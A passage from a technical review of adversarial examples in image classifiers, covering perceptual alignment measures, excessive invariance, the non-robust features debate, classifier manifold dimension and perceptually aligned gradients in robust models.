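Adversarial alignment measures where an attack changes an image, not what the change looks like. Suppose one attack on a photograph of a cat makes its face resemble a dog's, and another adds meaningless speckle to the same pixels in the same amounts. If the measure ignores whether each pixel value goes up or down, both attacks get the same score. Reversing every change in the first attack also leaves the score the same, even though it may make the face look less like a dog's. A high score is therefore consistent with a perceptually aligned attack but does not establish one. A low score is stronger evidence against alignment than a high score is for it, but it is not conclusive, because a change to the background may alter what people take the object to be.

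The calculation also uses people's judgments of the intact photograph only, not of the attacked image. Players marked the parts they considered important, but nobody asked them whether altering those parts in a particular way would change their answer.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a person and a model may select the same region but use it differently. They showed 199 people images in which only a chosen share of the important features was visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each image contained an animal. They gave 84 networks the same task and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more features appeared. Among the networks they had not trained on ClickMe data, those whose gradients matched ClickMe maps better also tended to have more human-like accuracy curves, with a correlation of 0.51. With Clicktionary maps, the correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically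 significant. Agreement about location is therefore at best a moderate guide to whether a network uses features as people do.

*Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues), a later workshop paper by many of the same researchers, also focuses on where perturbations fall. It describes alignment as the degree to which perturbations target pixels that are diagnostic for people.

### Perceptual distances and human judgement

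Perceptual distances are meant to measure how different two images look to people. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a neural network, compares the network's internal outputs at several layers and adds up the weighted differences. The weights come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted patches looked more like the original.

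LPIPS, a perceptual metric, avoids some obvious failures of the L2 norm. For example, shifting a striped image sideways by one pixel can give a large L2 norm because many pixel values change, even though the picture looks almost the same. appliedAI, a German organisation that reviews machine-learning research, discusses perceptual metrics as alternatives to the usual norms for defining adversarial examples.

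How different two images look does not determine whether they show different objects. Replacing the forest behind a monkey with a beach changes much of the picture but not the animal, while one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7. A perceptual distance may help to show whether people would notice a perturbation, but not whether it changes the features they use to recognise the object. Because LPIPS depends on a neural network, an attacker may also be able to find visible changes that it underestimates.

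The most direct test is to show people the attacked image, but the result depends on what they are asked. An experimenter can ask whether two images differ, what object an image shows, or which of two images looks more like a cat. Google DeepMind (2024) notes that earlier research had found people sensitive to large perturbations with clear shape cues, and it examines much smaller ones.

The test also needs a control image with an equally large perturbation that is not adversarial. Without it, mistakes people make because the image is degraded could be wrongly attributed to the attack's adversarial effect. The control should change the same parts of the image, since random noise spread over the whole picture may degrade a face less than an attack concentrated on it.

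### Changes that people notice and models ignore

The attacks discussed so far all change the model's answer, so they cannot reveal cases where the answer should change but does not. This failure is called excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) attributes it to classifiers relying on a few highly predictive features and disregarding the rest. For instance, a classifier that recognises zebras only by their stripes might give the same answer for a striped sofa. For almost any image, the researchers could change the content that identifies its class without changing the network's activations.

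Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls an input an invariance-based adversarial example if a perturbation has changed its true class but not the model's answer. This is a broader use of "adversarial example" than elsewhere in this report, because the model's mistake is to keep an answer that used to be right. Jacobsen found that models trained to resist perturbations up to a given norm were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended models.

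Training a model to resist small perturbations can teach it to ignore changes that matter to people. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing each pixel by 0.15 gives an L2 norm of 4.2 and leaves the digit easy to read. Changing 12 pixels from black to white gives a norm of only about 3.5, but if they close the gaps in a 3, the digit becomes an 8. A model trained to give the same answer for every perturbation with a norm up to 4.2 is therefore trained to classify the new 8 as a 3.

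Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested this with human labellers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small perturbations that changed the class people assigned to an image, while models proven robust to perturbations of that size kept their original answer. A proof that a model's answer will not change therefore doesn't ensure that the answer will stay correct.

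Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual constraints and studied much larger perturbations. Each step of the attack changes the image in a way that keeps the model confident in its original, correct answer, and the attacker enlarges the perturbation if it is smaller than a set minimum. On CIFAR-10, a network kept its answer with nearly full confidence at an L2 norm of 16, equivalent to changing every pixel value by more than a quarter of the brightness range.

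In a pilot test, five people recognised 85% of the clean images, 63% of those attacked with a perturbation of size 5, and 8% of those attacked at size 16, where they usually chose "cannot tell". With random noise of the same two sizes, they recognised 50% and 5%. With so few participants, the differences between the attack and random noise were too small to be reliable. The pilot shows that the model's answer stays the same when people can no longer recognise the image, but it does not show that the attack harms human recognition more than random noise does.

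Adversarial training gave no protection. A model with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks failed on all the heavily altered images by keeping its original answer, as the undefended model did. Because the undefended model already failed every time, this experiment could not have detected whether adversarial training increases vulnerability, as Jacobsen reported.

Borji's images also differ from Jacobsen's in that the perturbations mostly make an object unrecognisable rather than turn it into an example of another class. A classifier should decline to label such an image, but a standard classifier always picks one of its classes. Its confidence is therefore better evidence of a failure than the label it picks.

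These cases show that a model is not always more robust when it takes a larger perturbation to change its answer. A classifier that labelled every image "monkey" would never change its answer on a picture of a monkey, however much an attacker altered it. Under Linsley and colleagues' proposal, an attack should need a perturbation large enough for people to notice, but the model's answer should change once the perturbation has turned the object into something else.

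The size at which a perturbation changes an image's true class depends on the perturbation's direction, so no single norm can mark that point. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* (2025) offers a measure that rates a perturbation as more threatening the more closely it aligns with "unsafe directions", along which a large enough change would alter the true class. Under this measure, blur or compression can count as a minor threat despite a large norm, while a few strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 count as a serious one.

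## Why do attacks on standard models look like noise?

A perturbation made for a standard model usually looks like coloured speckle when magnified enough to see. Adding it to a photograph of a dog may make the model answer "cat" with high confidence, but nothing in the speckle resembles a cat. One explanation is that the speckle contains patterns that do help to tell cats from dogs, although people don't recognise them. Another is that the images a model confidently labels "cat" fill so much of the space of possible images that some lie close to any photograph, and most of them look nothing like cats.

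### Useful features that people do not recognise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the first explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

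average of [ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is a robust feature if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its relation to the label.

A feature that combines weak signals from many pixels can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose that half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image tend to be slightly higher in cats than in dogs, and the other half slightly lower, in a scattered pattern. Each value's average within each class is only 0.005 from the midpoint between the classes, while the values vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1, so no single value is much use. But if a model reverses the sign of the values that are lower in cats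 and averages all 3,072, the standard deviation falls to 0.1/√3,072, or about 0.0018, and the average gives the right class 99.7% of the time.

An attacker who changes every value by 0.01, less than three brightness steps, can move this average from +0.005 to −0.005, which changes its correlation with the label from 0.94 to −0.94. The perturbation looks like speckle because the raised and lowered values are scattered across the image. If the two classes also differed in overall brightness by 0.3, the same attack would barely affect that difference, so brightness would be a robust feature.

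Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. This would also explain why attacks designed for one model often fool others, since models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to people, but they did not test whether these features influence what people see.

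### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and attacked its training images until it gave a chosen wrong answer for each. They then relabeled each image with that wrong answer, so a slightly perturbed photograph of a bird might now be labeled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

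In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every bird "cat" and every cat "deer". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible objects would call birds "cat" and get nearly every clean photograph wrong.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from a reduced version of ImageNet |
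|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks whose training images labelled "cat" were all birds still recognised many real cats, and only the perturbations connected those images with cats. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations from the original network.

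A companion experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. The researchers altered unrelated photographs until they produced the same internal activations in a robust model as the original images did. A network trained normally on the altered photographs, without attacks, kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. Later tests make this result look much weaker, and changing the training images evidently does not replace adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported robust accuracy of about 12% with AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. At 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

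### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) noted that an attack towards "cat" may slightly strengthen robust cat features as well as non-robust ones. When the labels are random, the visible objects do not predict them, so even a slight strengthening could be informative. Goh trained a linear model on the random-label images using only ten provably robust features. It classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust features may account for part of the original result. On the fixed-rule images, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance. In those images, the robust features are strongly associated with the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse this. The 43.7% figure is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%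 figure.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, then labelled the 18,768 training images it misclassified with its own wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on clean images. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels pass on what the first network had learned. For example, if it associated green backgrounds with frogs, it might label a horse in a field "frog", and the new network could pick up the same association.

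Whether a network can learn the true classes from another network's wrong answers depends on how the attacker produces them. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong answer while pushing ten similar networks towards the correct one. The attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but its perturbations produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new perturbations. Although these images also carried the first network's wrong answers, they taught a new network almost nothing about the true classes. It reached 2.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

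Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile useful features, on any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, on a scale from −1 to 1, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network was trained on the same data until it had memorised the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its output on almost every test image. The network had been robust early in training, so its later fragility came from overfitting.

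In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can come from such "bugs" and said they had never denied it. Their claim was that fixing bugs would not be enough, because a model without any could still rely on non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models, and that training on the perturbed images does not help a model classify ordinary ones, which fits the idea that shared features cause transfer.

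Nakkiran calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous because every dataset has such features under it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh pointed out that a robust feature mixed with a useless but fragile pattern would also count as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows this. They answered that the fixed-rule experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results, because an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part and a new network would learn nothing helpful.

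### How useful the features are elsewhere

Predicting labels on images from the same source is a narrow test of whether a feature is useful. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help networks learn without labels by comparing altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They made one set of images from the features of a robust model and another from those of a standard model. For each of these three methods, and for ordinary training with labels, they divided the accuracy a network reached with each set by its accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

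Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular way of learning. But the images in the non-robust set still show ordinary objects that do not match their labels, and a network that learns without labels will tend to represent those objects instead of the faint patterns. The low ratio shows that the patterns are specialised, but it does not refute the original claim, which was only that the patterns predict labels.

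Evidence from medicine suggests that non-robust features are also unreliable when image quality changes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images. On microscope images of tissue, the network trained on perturbed images reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, although Goh's objection to random labels applies here too. A standard network trained on the correctly labelled tissue images reached 89%, and an adversarially trained one 76%. Blurring, noise and similar changes to the images reduced the standard network's accuracy to 25% and the adversarially trained network's to 46%. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on altered images in three of the other four sets. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard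 models even on clean images, and that robust models classify some of these images better.

Crawford and colleagues examined how often attacks use such features. They trained four more networks the same way as the attacked one and measured how much a perturbation changed their combined answer. A large change suggests that the perturbation alters features that all the networks learned, while a small change suggests that it exploits a flaw in a single network. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, many of the small perturbations that succeeded exploited such flaws, while most of the larger ones altered shared features.

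Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the perturbed image also affects the two types differently. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, but images made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time. Minimal-perturbation attacks stop at the smallest perturbation that works, so some of the noise they produce on standard models may reflect accidents of one network's training rather than anything it learned about the object.

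### Measuring the set of images that a network accepts

The second explanation concerns every image that a network would assign to a class, including images no camera would produce. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. A manifold is a space that can have fewer dimensions than the space around it, as a sheet of paper has two dimensions in a three-dimensional room. CIFAR-10 images lie in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

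To sample the manifold for "cat", the researchers start with random noise, with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They follow the gradient to raise the probability of "cat", clip any value that leaves that range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the collection's main directions, the ratio is

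(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the spread is in one direction.

The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions but only 1.035 times as far in 20, so the ratio can be used to estimate the dimension. For high-dimensional sets, even a million samples are too few, and the method gives only a lower bound.

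For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The network must therefore classify vastly more images as cats than people would.

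The samples support that conclusion, since those from the standard network look like noise. The comparison of dimensions is less fair, because a million images of pure random noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 therefore largely reflects the noise the search started from. It is still informative that the search could turn noise into images the network confidently classifies as cats while leaving them so close to noise, but this mainly shows that the manifold passes near almost every starting image.

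Photographs also cover only some of the images that people would call a cat. People recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures, and a small enough change to any pixel leaves a cat looking like a cat. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images that people accept therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, as a network's does. If the researchers had sampled the network's manifold by collecting photographs that the network confidently labels "cat", they would have found a ratio close to 10 there too. A fairer comparison would sample both sets in the same way, for instance by starting from noise and letting people's choices guide the changes.

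### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a high-dimensional manifold would make a network easy to attack. It treats the manifold as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with d dimensions and a random position in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (a term for the ellipsoid's limited size)

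The 6 comes from the variance of the difference between two random pixel values, which is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. If the manifold were a single point, d would be 0 and all 3,072 values would have to match, giving a squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512. An ellipsoid with more dimensions can match more of the image, so only the remaining D − d dimensions add to the first term. With d = 3,060, this term is 12/6 = 2.

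The ellipsoid is finite, so the second term still matters. In the researchers' simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, not to 2. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 norm of about 7, roughly four times the largest L2 norm possible within the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10. The model supports the direction of the effect, but with these settings it does not predict that attacks within that limit will succeed.

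To test the idea on real networks, Salvatore and colleagues sampled the manifolds of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds that lay further from the noise where the search started. The average participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs and a smaller set of ImageNet results followed the same pattern.

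This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not lower a network's dimension directly and check whether it became more robust. Adversarial training may change dimension and robustness separately. Part of the relation between distance and dimension also follows from the sampling method, because samples will keep the high dimension of random noise if the search barely moves from it.

### CLIP, gibberish and the recognisable classes

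The result also holds for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions rather than to sort images into a fixed list of classes. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and the samples looked like noise. A meaningless prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave much the same dimension and similar-looking samples.

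The gibberish prompt shows that the high dimension does not depend on the meaning of "bedroom", so measuring it reveals little about any particular concept. The threshold of 0.6 is also too high to include ordinary photographs of cats. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", compared with about 0.25 for white noise. The set above the threshold therefore differs from the images that CLIP would match with "cat" in normal use.

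Robust networks produced recognisable samples for a few classes. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. One with 60% produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of about 300. In a network with 43%, none of the samples were recognisable, and the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000. The researchers judged selected samples themselves, without a test with viewers, although attacks on robust models often look like real objects too. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

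### Whether the explanations compete

Salvatore and colleagues think non-robust features are an incomplete explanation. They argue that if these features were the only cause, robust models would just ignore them, whereas the whole manifold appears to shrink. They also object that treating the features as legitimate means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. But Engstrom and colleagues had already named high dimensionality as another possible cause of adversarial examples, and the two explanations are compatible.

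The features a classifier uses can determine the shape of the region it labels "cat". A classifier that relied only on the average of 3,072 faint traces would answer "cat" for every image on one side of a flat boundary. That region has all 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.55 would take a typical dog photograph well into it. Most images in the region would look nothing like a cat. Learning to ignore the faint traces would change both the features the classifier uses and the region's shape. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training would have this effect because a non-robust feature adds to the loss whenever an attack flips it, and interferes with other features stored in the same dimensions.

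However, a large region does not show that a network relies on useful features, because overfitting can also bring a class's region close to every image, as it did in Nakkiran's black-and-white example. Dimension alone cannot explain why, in the fixed-rule experiment, perturbations made with one network teach another to recognise real cats. Explaining that result still requires something like shared non-robust features. These features, though, cannot explain the perturbations that fool only one network.

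## Why do attacks on robust models often look like real objects?

When an attacker can change an image a great deal, a standard model usually ends up confidently mislabelling a grainy version of the original. With a robust model, the image often starts to look like the class the attacker chose. For example, a dog may acquire a cat's face. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, because following the model's gradient changes an image in ways that people recognise as the target class. This is probably because robust training makes a model respond much less to faint patterns, so an attacker has to change something visible. It has been harder to determine whether a model must be robust if attacks on it look like the target class.

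### The first observations

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels as an image. These images looked like noise for standard models, but for adversarially trained models they followed the edges of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

They then ran PGD with far larger limits than they had used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained one model against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.314 and attacked it with a limit of 4.7. The attacked images often looked like examples of another class. Standard models attacked with the same limits produced noisy versions of the original, so perturbation size does not explain the difference.

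Non-robust features may explain this. For an artificial dataset with one strong feature and many faint ones, Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training produces a linear classifier that relies mainly on the faint features, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the strong feature alone. An attack can fool the second classifier only by changing the strong feature. If people can see that feature, they will be able to see what the attack changed, but the proof doesn't require it to be visible.

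### Making images with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the effect into a way of making pictures. For ImageNet, the procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a class, measure the average of its training photographs and how their pixel values vary together, and draw a random image with the same statistics.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the chosen class with respect to the pixel values.
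3. Move the image a distance of 1, by the L2 norm, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the total change now has an L2 norm above 40, shrink it to 40. Return to step 2, and stop after 60 steps.

This is an ordinary targeted attack that starts from a random image and allows a very large change. The classifier had been trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a norm of 3 changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps, while a norm of 40 changes each by a tenth of the whole range. Santurkar and colleagues also used slightly modified versions of the procedure to fill in missing patches of photographs and turn rough sketches of animals into realistic pictures.

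Santurkar and colleagues compared their classifier's ImageNet pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The classifier did better on the Inception Score, with 259 against 233. This score is higher when a separate network labels the pictures confidently and finds many different classes among them. The classifier did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. They point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between models, so the network that computes the Inception Score may be overconfident about them.

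The classifier that made these pictures was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a model can produce recognisable objects without being good at recognising them. A model's perturbations may also be interpretable without showing the right object. A robust classifier trained only to tell horses from zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and attempts to use it to turn zebras into horses failed. Aligned gradients show which visible features a model uses, and those features may belong to the background.

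### The same effect without adversarial training

These results left open whether the effect came from robustness or from something peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested a different kind of robust model. In randomized smoothing, the model adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and averages the scores:

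g(x) = average of f(x + noise)

Here f is an ordinary network, usually trained on noisy images, and the noise at each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ. A small perturbation cannot change the average much, because the noisy copies of the original and of the perturbed image largely overlap. This gives a mathematical guarantee. If the two highest average scores are p₁ and p₂, the answer cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

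(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. In practice the model can only estimate the averages from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Kaur and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network with an L2 limit of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The results resembled the target classes, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network again produced noise. The attack tended to produce one coherent object when smoothing was stronger, and scattered pieces of the object across the image when it was weaker. Even the better images had flaws, such as several overlapping solar dishes.

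The main experiments used a network trained with random noise and no attacks, so adversarial training cannot be the only source of aligned gradients. Smoothed models also have a robustness guarantee, so they don't just seem robust because attacks on them fail. Some of the alignment may still come from averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which cancels some of the speckle.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

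Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any perturbed images, and then measured their robustness. For an image x with label y, the training loss was

L(x, y) + λ × Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t)) ]

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, fₜ is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is a reference gradient, a direction that should make the image look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the network's gradient points the same way as the reference gradient, so the term penalises gradients that point elsewhere. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

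Nobody has a list of correct reference gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the current image towards an example of class t, which is either one fixed training image, the average of the class's training images, or the most similar image from a sample of the class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the score of the data distribution, which is the direction that makes an image more probable. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the score for images in general from the score for images of class t gives the direction that makes class t more likely:

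∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a small CNN, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Training | Clean images | L2 limit of 0.5 | L-infinity limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned, one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned, most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
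| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four kinds of alignment made the network much more robust, and the diffusion version came close to adversarial training under the L2 limit. With an L2 limit of 1, which none of the networks had trained for, the diffusion version scored 30.4%, better than the two adversarially trained networks (25.3% and 18.8%). It also did better on a vision transformer trained from scratch, scoring 61.0% against 43.0% under the L2 limit of 0.5. Increasing λ made the attacks more readable and the network more robust.

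However, these results do not show that readable gradients caused the robustness. In the version with one fixed image r for each class, the reference gradient, r − x, is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², a score that falls as the image x gets further from r. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards comparing each image with a stored template. This rule is crude but very smooth, and smoothness alone would make a network harder to attack, even though a direction towards one arbitrary photograph of a cat has little to do with how people recognise cats.

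A larger experiment supports this. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the size of its gradient, but did not constrain what the gradient looked like. Its gradients still looked like the images, much as those of adversarially trained models do. The model classified 51.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and training it took about 63% as much computation. The penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activation functions, which may be why earlier attempts had disappointing results.

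Smaller gradients could therefore produce both robustness and readable attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found some evidence that alignment directly improves robustness. When they trained a network to concentrate its gradient on the edges in an image, with no penalty on the gradient's size, it became considerably more robust. They describe the gains from Ganz and colleagues' method on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as small.

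### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for why a smaller gradient should look more like an object. It starts from the idea that natural images form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A step along this surface turns one plausible image into another, for instance by lengthening a dog's ears, while a step off it adds something that photographs do not contain, such as coloured speckle.

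Any small perturbation and the gradient each have a part along the surface and a part off it. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if the off-surface part of random noise accounts for only a small share of the change in the model's output. They prove that, for very small noise, this share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface.

A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the surface runs in the direction of the first pixel, and the gradient is (3, 4). Random noise of equal strength in both pixels changes the output by an average squared amount proportional to 3² + 4² = 25. Changes to the second pixel move the image off the surface, and they account for 16/25, or 64%, of both the noise's effect and the gradient's squared length. If training reduces the gradient to (3, 1), both shares fall to 10%, and following the gradient mostly moves the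 image along the surface.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training tends to reduce the off-surface part of the gradient more than the part along the surface, even though it does not distinguish between the two. A model must respond to some changes along the surface to tell classes apart, so reducing that part of the gradient makes its answers worse. It can reduce the off-surface part without making its answers worse, because the training images never vary in that direction. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

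They also distinguish the parts of an image that carry information about its class from those that do not. The best possible classifier would ignore a background unrelated to the label, so its gradient would lie only on the informative parts. In one test, they added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distraction. A robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was far larger than in a standard network. In a dataset with many varied classes, though, the background often helps predict the label, and then even the best possible classifier's gradient would include it. The classifier that linked horses with blue sky used the background in this way.

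To put a number on alignment, Srinivas and colleagues compared each model's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, using LPIPS. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, including adversarial training, smoothing and a penalty on gradient size, each at many strengths. All the methods gave the same three stages:

- With weak robust training, the network still responds strongly to changes off the surface, and its gradient looks like noise.
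- With a moderate amount, this response shrinks while the response along the surface stays about the same. The network remains accurate, and its gradient is most similar to the score.
- With too much, the network also stops responding to changes along the surface, including those that distinguish the classes. Its accuracy drops steeply, and its gradient looks less like the score again.

Attacks on more robust models are therefore not always more readable. But the score is only a proxy for the gradient of an ideal classifier. It describes what makes an image typical of its class, including features that all photographs share, so Ganz and colleagues subtracted the general score. LPIPS is also not a substitute for asking viewers.

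The account may apply only near real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues produced images by starting from noise, and these varied in quite different directions from photographs, even for robust networks. Including more of those directions in the comparison raised the match only about as much as adding random directions would. So a network's gradient at a photograph may lie close to the surface of natural images even if the network also accepts many images far from that surface.

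Research on privacy offers newer, indirect support. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a face-recognition model and an image generator to reconstruct faces from the recognition model's training data. The generator can only produce plausible faces, so the attack should work best on models whose gradients point along the surface of natural images. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) examined 13 kinds of training in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* and found that more robust models generally revealed more about their training data.

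The relationship was weak under the usual tests but became much clearer when Smith and colleagues strengthened the attack and used a robust network to identify the faces. Of the faces reconstructed from one adversarially trained model, a standard network matched 43% to the right person and a robust network matched 90%. Because both figures come from networks, the experiment does not show how many of the faces a person would recognise.

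### Readable attacks on a model that was not robust

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if people can typically interpret the attacks on it. They built a defence without adversarial training that appeared to confirm this.

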